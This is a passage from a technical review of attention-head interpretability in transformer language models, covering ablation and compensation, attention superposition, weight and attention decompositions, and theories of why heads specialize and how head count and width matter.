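The ablation method also affects normalization. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the final residual stream on all of the tokens where the head mattered most, while mean ablation did so on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Rushing and Nanda also zeroed a head in that model's last layer, where no head or neuron can respond, and the correct token's logit sometimes rose. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization. Their result is compatible with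 the estimate of 30% because they swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap doesn't necessarily shrink the stream.

### How much compensation is released opposition?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different sources of compensation together. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name in Mary-and-John sentences and split the result exactly:

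$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the fall in the margin, $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, $R$ is the amount by which copy-suppressing heads relax, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of compensation. Relaxed suppression supplied 0.32 logits and the other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. When twenty or more heads were removed, the other heads and feed-forward layers supplied at least twice as much as the copy-suppressing heads.

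Known copy-suppressing heads therefore can't explain most of the compensation in this model. But $B$ also includes any counterweights outside that group, such as the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied, so a large $B$ doesn't show that the components contributing to it were inactive beforehand.

Compensation depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model ended 0.05 logits above its original margin, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended 0.38 below. Before the removal, heads that suppress the margin had reduced it by about 25% in the smaller model and about 5% in the larger one, so the larger model had less suppression to relax. Its other heads also responded less. In a related test that removed about 0.8 logits, they offset about 9% of the loss that remained after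 suppression relaxed, compared with about 80% in the smaller model.

If this trend held for other abilities, compensation would explain fewer of the removable heads in large models than in small ones. The 70% figure for Chinchilla is a reason not to assume this, although it comes from removing whole attention layers in a factual task.

### Insurance, calibration or standing opposition

Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn to compensate to protect against the loss of individual components. Dropout, which some training methods use, would reward this because it randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. But Chinchilla 7B compensates even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that gradient descent itself might occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness in the same way.

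The best-studied compensating components have other uses, so there is less need to explain them as insurance. Removing the copy-suppression head makes GPT-2 small worse at predicting ordinary text, so the head is useful even when no other head fails. Rushing and Nanda saw backup name movers copying names in other kinds of text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. This fits iterative inference, the idea that each layer works on the error remaining in the prediction so far. On this view, a later head does a task whenever an earlier head has left it undone, and compensation is a by-product.

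A second explanation is calibration, or matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small was slightly overconfident with its copy-suppression head and became underconfident when they removed the head's direct effect. Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern in the four smaller Pythia models they studied. The middle layers favored the right name more strongly than the final output did, and later suppression may correct this excess. The excess and the suppression broadly rose and fell together at several points in training, though this is only a correlation. McDougall and colleagues allowed that improved calibration might be incidental, and that the head may exist only to stop naive copying.

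Calibration would explain why opposition develops, and the dose law describes what happens to that opposition when a researcher removes its target, so the two are compatible. The alternative to standing opposition is a reserve that stays inactive until something fails. A researcher can detect a reserve by weakening a head slightly instead of removing it. Suppose a later head contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 after the removal of an earlier head's signal. If the earlier head was suppressing the later head in proportion to that signal, with own = 2 and $\gamma = -2$, the later head will contribute 1 at a dose of one half. If the later head is a reserve that switches on only after a more serious loss, it will still contribute 0.

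Ahmad and colleagues accept that a reserve component would refute their account. The seven GPT-2 heads that followed the law are not reserve components, but the mildest weakening they tried was a dose of one half, and doses closer to 1 would be a sharper test. Distinguishing insurance from calibration would require training otherwise identical models, some of which lose random heads during training. The insurance hypothesis predicts markedly more compensation in those models, while the calibration hypothesis gives no reason to expect it.

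## The case that the head is the wrong unit

The surplus and compensation views differ on how many heads matter, but the third view holds that both are wrong to count heads. A model's designers choose how many heads a layer has, and later layers receive those heads' outputs only as a sum. Gradient descent therefore doesn't directly favor putting one function in one head. If functions don't correspond to individual heads, the question of whether a particular head is specialized or redundant may have no useful answer.

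*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* shows that heads can divide a computation in different ways, using transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, so the correct computation is known in advance. The model must update a separate prediction for each factor. The theory specifies only the heads' combined contribution to each update. Some heads specialized in one factor, some worked with others on a single factor, and some served several. The outcome depended on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training. A head could look uninterpretable even when the layer carried out exactly the predicted computation.

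### Fitting more functions than heads into a layer

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer can carry more functions than it has heads by spreading a function over several heads and using the same head for several functions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* proposed it after experiments with small one-layer models that had to learn patterns like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head can't learn both patterns without also promoting incorrect phrases like "keep … in bay". When there were more such patterns than heads, the models encoded each pattern in at least two heads.

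Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) then worked out how two heads can handle a large number of these patterns. Applied to the English phrases, the method is as follows:

1. Head A attends from the current word to itself and predicts as if "keep" had occurred. It raises "mind" at "in", "bay" at "at", and "wraps" at "under".
2. Head B attends to "keep" if that word is present, and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, head B attends to the current word and writes the exact opposite of head A.

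Without head B, the model would predict "mind" after every "in", but with it, the model makes that prediction only after "keep". In this idealized version, each head still does one thing that a person can describe, and Anthropic was no longer sure that superposition was the right name for it. In the trained models, the division was less clean, and each head handled some of the patterns. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a related mechanism, in which two heads divide the important tokens between them and their outputs add up to the right answer. When a head attends to its second-priority token, its first-priority token must be absent, so its output can convey that absence too.

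A later toy model comes closer to the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) began with five ideal functions, each with its own attention pattern $A_f$ and OV circuit $V_f$, and trained a table of coefficients $M_{hf}$ to compress them into two heads. With $X$ for the token vectors and $m_f$ for the pair of coefficients belonging to function $f$, the two heads together write

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_f M_{hf}A_f\Big)X\Big(\sum_g M_{hg}V_g\Big)=\sum_{f,g}(m_f\cdot m_g)\,A_f X V_g$$

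The terms with $f=g$ are the intended functions, and the rest are interference, in which one function selects the token and another determines what to write about it. A final step sets negative outputs to zero.

A smaller invented case has three functions, P, Q and R, each of which should write 1 unit toward its own answer. Their coefficients in heads 1 and 2 are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These are vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, so $m_f\cdot m_g$ is 1 for a function with itself and −0.5 for two different functions. This is also the worst case for interference, because any token that one function selects would produce 1 unit through each of the three OV circuits. The table gives the amounts written toward the answers of P, Q and R, in that order.

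| Active function | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Q | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| R | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Two heads perform three functions, P, Q and R, without error. Ablating head 1 eliminates P but leaves 0.75 units for Q and R. A researcher who records only right and wrong answers would therefore call head 1 specialized in P, even though it contributes to all three functions. Ablating head 2 leaves 0.25 units toward both Q and R whichever is active, so the model can no longer distinguish Q from R.

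The scheme works only if the functions are rarely active together, because when P and Q are both active, each gets 0.5 units instead of 1. Anthropic also saw superposition mainly when the OV circuits were sparse, which fits the formula, since a sparse circuit ignores most of the tokens that other functions select. Unlike real attention, the example uses negative attention weights, which softmax never produces. It also needs a feed-forward layer to remove the negative outputs.

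Models that learn their own attention patterns show hints of such sharing. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports it in regression models with too few heads for their tasks. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a layer with eight small heads had to distinguish 12,800 classes. On average, each head gave the correct token only about 80% of its attention. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the model worse, as would happen if the heads' errors partly cancel. The paper calls this preliminary evidence. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) suggests that apparent duplicates in language models, such as the multiple induction heads or the name movers in GPT-2 small, may also be a sign of superposition.

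### Heads with several jobs

Researchers noticed early that the roles assigned to heads overlap. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested every head in BERT separately for each of several roles, so a head could have more than one. Across four tasks, between 42% and 89% of the heads that attended to grammatically related words also counted as local heads, which attend to nearby words. The two labels may describe the same behavior, because grammatically related words are often next to each other.

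Luger and colleagues found a clearer case in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of numbers and of long words. In 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", it attends from the second piece to the first, and in "interpretability" it attends from "ability" back to "interpret". The three behaviors account for most of the examples the researchers saw, and they formed separate clusters when the head's queries, keys and outputs were plotted along their main directions of variation.

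Even this simple behavior, attending strongly from the second piece of a year to the first, occurred only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and the analysis of individual examples had both suggested that it extended to 1999.

A head can have several jobs without being in superposition. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, up to 64 in GPT-2 small. If it uses a separate direction for each job, later layers can tell the jobs apart from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head works this way. If it does, the only problem is that a single label is too coarse, and the head is still a meaningful unit.

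Another head in the same model may do a single job that looks like several. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head also helped classify sentiment and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, its query encoded that the model was about to mention something, its key marked the relevant content, and its OV circuit copied that content. The features differed between settings and were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, but they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

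A third head is only partly understood. It was tested on 185 sentences that list five cities and wrongly state that all are in one country, when one is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happens because the head's weights give a country a query that points away from the keys for that country's cities (an average cosine similarity of −0.47) and is unrelated to the keys for other cities (+0.01).

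On ordinary text, however, the pattern was hard to recognize. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The visible tokens were therefore a poor guide to what the head was matching, and testing it only on lists of cities would have made its function seem too simple.

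### Functions spread over several heads

To find functions that are spread across heads, researchers need a method that doesn't treat each head as a separate unit. One option is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied this method to the combined output of an attention layer. One feature responded mainly to an earlier "Which" in the text, and three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variation in its strength. The paper's induction feature, however, did not depend on several heads in this way.

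Autoencoders decompose only what a layer writes. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the whole layer instead. Their method, low-rank sparse attention, substitutes about 6,000 small units for the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M, and about 32,000 units for the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A unit $u$ has an attention pattern, like a head, but it reads only one direction $w_v$ and writes only one direction $w_o$. Its output is therefore a single number times a fixed vector:

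$$z_i^{(u)} = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(u)}_{ij}\,\big(x_j \cdot w_v^{(u)}\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^{(u)}\, w_o^{(u)}$$

At each position, only the $K$ units with the largest $z$ contribute, where $K$ is 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. He et al. trained the units to match the original layer's output as closely as possible.

Many of the resulting units have narrow jobs, such as induction for last names or abbreviations. When Llama processes "36+62=", three units retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In the 2026 conference version, He and colleagues also report induction units that match characters instead of whole tokens.

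He and colleagues estimated each head's share of every unit's output in Pythia-160M and counted how many heads it took to supply more than 90%. About half of the units needed only one head, about a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. In the main text, however, they report that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which is half of what this count implies. The lower figure would fit a stricter definition of at least three heads, but they don't explain the difference.

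One of the divided units performs induction only for the word "you", for example after a repeated "thank". Two induction heads in layer 5 contribute almost equally to it. Labeling them as induction heads would have been correct, but it would not have shown that they produce this behavior together.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested more directly whether combining heads matters. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature moved information with its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. At the same error, the one-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

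Jermyn and colleagues considered this moderate evidence for superposition. Part of the gap would be expected even without superposition, because a feature that can mix several attention patterns can fit the data in more ways. They also decomposed the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, which took roughly half as many active features as decomposing the two layers separately. If functions also extend across layers, a method that replaces one layer at a time can't find the whole unit either.

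### Splitting the weights themselves

A replacement layer may match the output of the original but compute it differently. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this by dividing up the original weights. Their model, trained at the company Goodfire, has 67 million parameters and four layers with six heads each. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

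$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

There are endless ways to write such a sum, so the training procedure imposes two further conditions. As few pieces as possible should be necessary at any position in a text, and removing the unnecessary ones, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the model's predictions. To enforce the second condition, the procedure searches during training for the combinations whose removal changes the predictions most. The finished decomposition uses almost 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 are necessary at an average position.

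For attention, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the query matrices of all six heads as one large matrix, and did the same for the keys. A piece can therefore belong to one head or extend over several. For the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$, this gives

$$\text{score}^{(h)}_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} a_c(i)\; s^{(h)}_{cc'}(i-j)\; b_{c'}(j)$$

where $a_c(i)$ is how strongly query piece $c$ responds at position $i$, and $b_{c'}(j)$ is how strongly key piece $c'$ responds at position $j$. All the heads share these responses. Only $s^{(h)}$, the weight that a pair of pieces has at a given distance, differs from head to head.

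In layer 1, the second of the four, no query or key piece was confined to one head, and most had some weight in all six. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that the computations are distributed, since a small weight in a head may have no effect there, so they examined three behaviors in detail.

The first is attention to the previous token. Head 1 of this layer gives that token about 60% of its attention and would normally count as the layer's previous-token head, but other heads attend to it too. One query piece and one key piece, both active at nearly every position, together increase attention to nearby tokens in several heads. Ablating this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query piece made no visible difference.

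The heads share a mechanism that determines where they attend, but they don't seem to copy the same information. Their OV circuits mostly read directions that overlap no more than chance would predict, and in some cases less. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as a weak result. The heads may divide the information because each can pass on at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore look like duplicates while carrying different parts of the previous token's vector.

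The same query piece also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and together they direct attention back to the last boundary in the text. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, and head 2 only to very recent ones. Head 1, the previous-token head, also takes part, so attending to the previous token is not its only function.

The third behavior is much more concentrated. A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" combines with key pieces for "it" and "there", which helps detect phrases like "there is". The interaction is strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and negligible in the other four. So the same layer contains some functions spread across many heads and one nearly confined to a single head.

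### Why the head may still be a useful unit

Induction is the main counterexample to the third view. The features that Jermyn et al. linked to induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads, and Xu nearly eliminated the ability to copy a random pair by removing three or four such heads. He et al. themselves ask why a single head mostly implements some functions, including induction, while other functions are spread across heads. So the third view can't apply equally to all functions.

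A decomposition can also create divisions of its own. An induction head has to copy any token, so its OV circuit needs many dimensions. Low-rank sparse attention allows each unit only one, so it must split induction into separate units for last names, abbreviations, "you" and so on. Luger and colleagues object that such a behavior may be easier to understand whole. If they are right, the share of units spread over several heads measures how often these pieces are spread out, rather than how often whole functions are. The units aren't fully independent either. In Pythia, 64 units share each QK circuit, because giving units their own smaller circuits made the replacement much worse. Most of the Pythia units are also never active.

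The decomposition of weights has different weaknesses. The model it was applied to is tiny by current standards, and six heads per layer may leave less room for specialization than the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Running the model with only the pieces rated necessary raised its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of pieces rated unnecessary whose removal severely degraded the predictions.

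A function spread across several heads doesn't prove superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads they use, and previous-token attention spread over five heads doesn't meet that definition by itself. Luger and colleagues looked for behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear in a group, and as of May 2026 they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. Previous-token attention doesn't qualify, because it is easy to recognize in head 1 alone.

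### Testing whether a proposed unit is real

Luger and colleagues propose trying to split a head that has several jobs into separate heads. For a head that handles line breaks, years and long words, researchers would look for weights for three new heads, one for each job, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. If they did, and each did only its own job, the three new heads would describe the model better than the original head does.

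Pieces of a model that can reproduce its output may not be the whole mechanism, as an example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". When they removed all but six pieces of the weights, the probability rose to 0.895. But when they searched for the most damaging way to restore some of the other pieces, it fell below 0.0005. The six pieces could produce the right word, but they couldn't suppress the other computations that compete with it in the real model. A set of 150 pieces held up much better under the same kind of search, at 0.443.

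A real unit also shouldn't depend on the settings of the method that found it. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number used hardly changed. But with transcoders, a common way of decomposing feed-forward layers, the number of features grew almost in proportion to the number allowed, often because broad features split into narrower ones.

The most direct way to compare heads with another kind of unit would be to apply the definition of a specialized head to both. Researchers would describe the unit's job in advance, remove the unit from the original model, and measure the damage to that job and to everything else on new text. They would then do the same with the best single head and the best small group of heads. The unit is the better choice if removing it harms the job as much and everything else less. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their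 previous-token piece with other query pieces and showed that it matters for attention to recent tokens, but they didn't compare it with whole heads or measure which predictions got worse.

Decomposition methods can also be tested on models whose computation is known, because the correct units are then known too. The transformers in *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* would suit this test. A method should recover the independent factors whether training gave each factor its own head or spread it over several.

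## Why heads come to differ: data, capacity and gradient descent

Heads in the same layer start out interchangeable. If two had exactly the same starting weights, every training step would change both in the same way and they would stay identical, unless training added separate noise to each. Random starting weights make them slightly different. Whether training develops that difference into distinct functions depends on the data and on how much the layer has to compute relative to its number of heads.

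### A task simple enough to solve

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) follows this process in a model simple enough to analyze exactly. Each sequence contains $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal is a mix of a few feature directions $k^*_1, k^*_2, \dots$, which are the same in every sequence. The main example has two features. One is always present with the same sign, and the other has a random sign in each sequence.

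The attention layer is just as bare. Head $h$ has one learned vector $k_h$ in place of a full QK circuit. It scores each token by the dot product with $k_h$, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the tokens. The layer then averages its $H$ heads:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)_\ell\, X_\ell$$

There is no OV circuit to train, so heads can differ only in where they attend. The overlap

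$$m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k^*_f$$

measures how strongly head $h$ responds to feature $f$. Sagitova and colleagues proved that when $D$ is large, these overlaps and a few numbers describing the rest of the heads' weights are enough to predict the whole course of training.

With two heads, a good solution is for one to respond to $k^*_1 + k^*_2$ and the other to $k^*_1 - k^*_2$, so that one of them matches the signal whichever sign $k^*_2$ has. Training finds this solution in two phases. In an example with 10,000 dimensions and ten tokens per sequence, both heads begin to respond to the constant feature, $k^*_1$, at about time 1, where time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Their overlaps with the flipping feature, $k^*_2$, stay close to zero until about time 10, when one becomes positive and the other negative.

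### Why separation takes longer

Responding slightly more to the constant feature improves the output on average from the first step, so both heads get the same push toward it. A head whose overlap with the flipping feature is exactly zero gets no push toward that feature, because a small positive overlap helps on half of the sequences and hurts on the other half, and the two effects cancel.

This balance is unstable, though. Once one head leans slightly toward plus and the other toward minus, leaning further reduces the error, and the push grows in proportion to the lean. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, work out how long the escape takes in a version where every feature averages to zero. Growth in proportion to size is exponential, so

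$$m(\tau) = m(0)\,e^{C\tau}$$

where $C$ measures how sharply the error curves downward around the balance point. The starting overlap between a random vector and a fixed direction is about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the starting weights. The time needed to reach some fixed overlap $\varepsilon$ is therefore roughly

$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{C}\ln\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

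With 10,000 dimensions and $\eta = 1$, the overlap starts near 0.01 and must grow a hundredfold to reach 1, which takes about $4.6/C$. With 100 million dimensions it must grow ten-thousandfold, which takes about $9.2/C$, only twice as long. The separation time is therefore of order $\log D$, while the time to learn the constant feature doesn't depend on $D$. Learning the constant feature takes on the order of $D$ sequences, and the separation takes on the order of $D \log D$. The proof assumes small starting weights and a weak constant feature, but simulations outside those limits behaved the same way.

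Exponential growth from a tiny start also looks sudden. The overlap is too small to affect the error for most of the waiting time, and then it becomes large within a short interval. Sharp changes in a training curve therefore don't require a sudden change in what drives the heads apart.

When several features differ in strength, the heads learn them one after another, starting with the one that varies most. With three features and eight heads, the heads end up close to the eight combinations of plus and minus, so each head responds to all three features. Heads that start with the wrong sign for a feature can switch later, until plus and minus are evenly split. These heads are specialized by any reasonable standard, but none is dedicated to a single feature.

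### How much data it takes

A model usually sees more data the longer it trains, so it is hard to tell whether heads need the time or the data. Catteau and colleagues separated the two by training small BERT models, with 32 heads each, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, all for 10,000 steps. They trained five models per set size. The largest set had only 7.7 million tokens.

They looked for syntactic heads on 1,000 newspaper sentences with known grammar. A head's score is the share of words for which it picks out the grammatical parent, such as the verb on which a subject depends. On small training sets, the models overfitted early and the best head's score stayed low. As the training sets grew, the score rose steeply over a narrow range of sizes, and the error on new text fell abruptly. The rise appeared at every learning rate they tried, though the training set size at which it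 occurred depended somewhat on the learning rate, because they took each model from the point in training where it predicted new text best.

The experiment shows that attention patterns matching grammar form only with a minimum amount of training data, and that more passes over a small dataset don't make up for having too little. It doesn't show that the model relies on the heads with these patterns, because Catteau and colleagues measured attention but did not ablate any heads.

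The solvable model suggests why the range is narrow. Catteau and colleagues fixed a set of $N$ training sequences and studied the weights that minimize the training error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights (weight decay). The solution depends on the number of sequences per dimension, $\alpha = N/D$, and as $N$ and $D$ grow together, it changes qualitatively at a critical value of $\alpha$. Below it, both heads ignore the flipping feature. Above it, their overlaps with the feature grow away from zero in opposite directions, and the curve of test error has a kink. This is a phase transition in the exact sense, but for a real model of finite size the term can only be an analogy, as Catteau and colleagues accept.

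The critical amount of data and the waiting time turn out to depend on the same number. Near zero overlap, specializing reduces the training objective once $\alpha C$ exceeds $\lambda$, so under a strong penalty

$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{C} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\tau}{\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)} \to \frac{1}{C}$$

A feature that takes long to learn then also takes a lot of data. Some abrupt changes during a language model's training could therefore happen because the model has seen enough text for a feature to be worth a separate head, rather than because of a quirk of the optimizer.

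When features differ in strength, the model learns them in a series of transitions, from strongest to weakest. Catteau and colleagues saw the same order in transformers trained on an artificial language where three groups of earlier positions matter to different degrees. They did not see it in BERT, where scores for the four most common grammatical relations all rose at about the same set size. Those relations may be similar in strength, or they may all depend on one underlying ability.

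### Heads that differ only by fitting noise

When the penalty on large weights is weak, the solvable model has a third phase between the two already described. The table compares all three phases for two heads.

| Phase | Response to the constant feature | Response to the flipping feature | Weights of the two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | equal | none | the same |
| Heads that differ by noise | equal | none | different |
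| Specialized heads | equal | opposite | different |

In the middle phase, the heads have different weights and so attend to different tokens. These differences come only from chance patterns in the training sequences, so they help the layer fit those sequences but carry no information about the flipping feature. This phase can even postpone specialization, so that a layer with a weak penalty needs more data before its heads learn the feature.

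Different attention patterns therefore don't prove useful specialization. A researcher who compared these two heads would correctly conclude that they aren't duplicates, but might then look for two functions that don't exist. In real specialization, unlike in the middle phase, the difference between the heads improves predictions on new data. The BERT scores are less open to this mistake because they compare attention with known grammar in sentences that the models had not trained on.

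The calculation behind these phases uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that relies on an unproved assumption in this setting. Simulations with 6,000 dimensions agreed with the calculation, including in the middle phase, but Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is most likely to fail when the penalty is weak.

### Why several small heads can beat one large one

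The single-location model explains how heads separate once a layer has several, but not why a layer should have several. The usual explanation is that a token may need to attend to more than one thing at once. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, argues that several heads help even when every token has a single target.

Take $m$ items, each of which should attend to exactly one other item. The layer represents them as vectors with $d$ entries. If $d$ is smaller than $m$, the vectors can't all be perpendicular, so each item looks slightly like many others. The budget is the total key dimension $D_K = h\,d_k$, for $h$ heads with keys of $d_k$ entries. In Adler's construction, a head gives a correct pair a score of about $d_k$. If the head is responsible for $B$ items, their resemblances add noise of about

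$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

to every score. To keep this noise below a fixed fraction of the signal, $d_k$ must be at least proportional to $(B/d)^2 \log m$.

A single head has to serve all $m$ items, so its budget is proportional to $(m/d)^2 \log m$. If the items are divided among $m/d$ heads, each head serves only $d$ of them and needs keys of size proportional to $\log m$, so the total budget is proportional to $(m/d)\log m$. For 512 items in 64 dimensions, $m/d$ is 8, so a single head needs about eight times the budget of eight heads combined, ignoring constants.

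The argument relies on a nonlinear step that keeps the heads distinct. If a layer only added up its heads' scores, many small heads would be equivalent to one large head. Adler mainly studies a layer that takes the highest score from any head, then checks that the advantage of having several heads remains with ordinary softmax. Adler proves that no design, with any number of heads, can do much better than the multi-head one. However, the comparison covers only one single-head design, and a cleverer one might do better than that.

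In trained layers, the smallest budget that reached an accuracy score of 0.99 followed the formula closely. It was about $1.19\,(m \log m)/d$, a fit that explained 94% of the variation across the sizes tested. With 512 items in 64 dimensions, several small heads together reached that score, but no single head did within the budgets tried. The best number of heads rose roughly in line with $m/d$, and at the smallest successful budgets each head's keys had only 5 to 24 entries. The advantage of using several heads shrank when the vectors were less crowded. In a test where the layer had to retrieve a message from the right item, one head was competitive for 64 items in 32 dimensions but failed in 16 dimensions.

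On this account, another possible explanation for the pruning results is that a layer has many heads because small heads interfere less, but has more capacity than its data require. Adler also suggests that several heads might carry the same important relation because repetition reduces noise. Adler is interpreting other people's pruning experiments and did not test this interpretation by ablation.

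### How many heads, and how wide

Making heads narrower eventually stops helping, because a head with very short keys can't distinguish many tokens. *SAS* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of heads from 1 to 96 in a model whose vectors have 768 entries and whose standard version has 12 heads and 125 million parameters. Perplexity was 6.08 with one head, was lowest at 5.82 with 12 heads of 64 entries each, and rose again with more heads. The best setting was only about 4% better than a single head per layer, which suggests that average prediction quality depends little on how a layer is divided into heads.

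Models that predict text about equally well on average can still differ greatly on particular tasks, as pruning experiments showed. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with the same total attention budget, divided into either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They varied the heads only in the quarter of layers that can attend to the whole text. They tested the models on RULER, a benchmark that involves finding and combining information in texts of up to 262,144 tokens. The table gives the results after training on long texts.

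| Entries per head | Full-attention heads, 0.6B model | Of these, retrieval heads | RULER score, 0.6B | RULER score, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 41.2 | 50.9 |

Fewer, wider heads did better at both model sizes. The order is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps, because the smaller model's figures are averages over three runs that varied considerably (standard deviations of 3.6 to 7.8 points) and the larger model had only one run per setting. Head width barely affected training loss or scores on short tasks.

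The number of retrieval heads stayed at six to eight while the total number of heads fell from 96 to 24, so their share rose from about 7% to 26%, even though the data and the budget were the same. The percentage of a model's heads that are specialized therefore depends partly on how many heads its designers divide each layer into. If the number of specialized heads stays roughly constant, as it did for retrieval, adding heads will make a model look more redundant.

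Most of the benefit seems to come from better selection of tokens. Tokui and colleagues also trained versions with eight heads per layer in which they widened only the queries and keys, or only the values. Widening the queries and keys gave a score of 37.8, while widening the values gave 31.3, no better than the model with 128 entries throughout.

These results are compatible with Adler's. In Adler's main experiments, a head had to pick its target from 16 items in context. A retrieval head in RULER has to score the right token above up to a quarter of a million others, which plausibly takes wider keys. The best head width probably depends on the task, because choosing it involves a trade-off between interference within a head and the precision the task requires.

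### When there are too few heads

In *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a task needs more separate lookups than a layer has heads. Their simplest example is adding the largest and smallest numbers in a list. With two heads, one can find the maximum and the other the minimum, and the feed-forward block only has to add them.

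With one head, the layer must squeeze both into a single weighted average. Very different lists then produce nearly the same average, and the feed-forward block has to tell them apart. For a task with $D$ lookups (here $D$ is a number of lookups, not a dimension), a list of $T$ items, and $s < D$ heads with $n$ entries each, they proved that reducing the error to $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^k$ parameters, where

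$$k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(n+1)s + 1} - 1$$

For the maximum and minimum of 128 numbers, with one head of two entries, $k$ is 6.5, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies this lower bound by about 3 million. For 256 numbers, $k$ is 14.5. A single head can avoid the problem if it is wide enough to pass on the entire list, but the width needed grows with the list's length.

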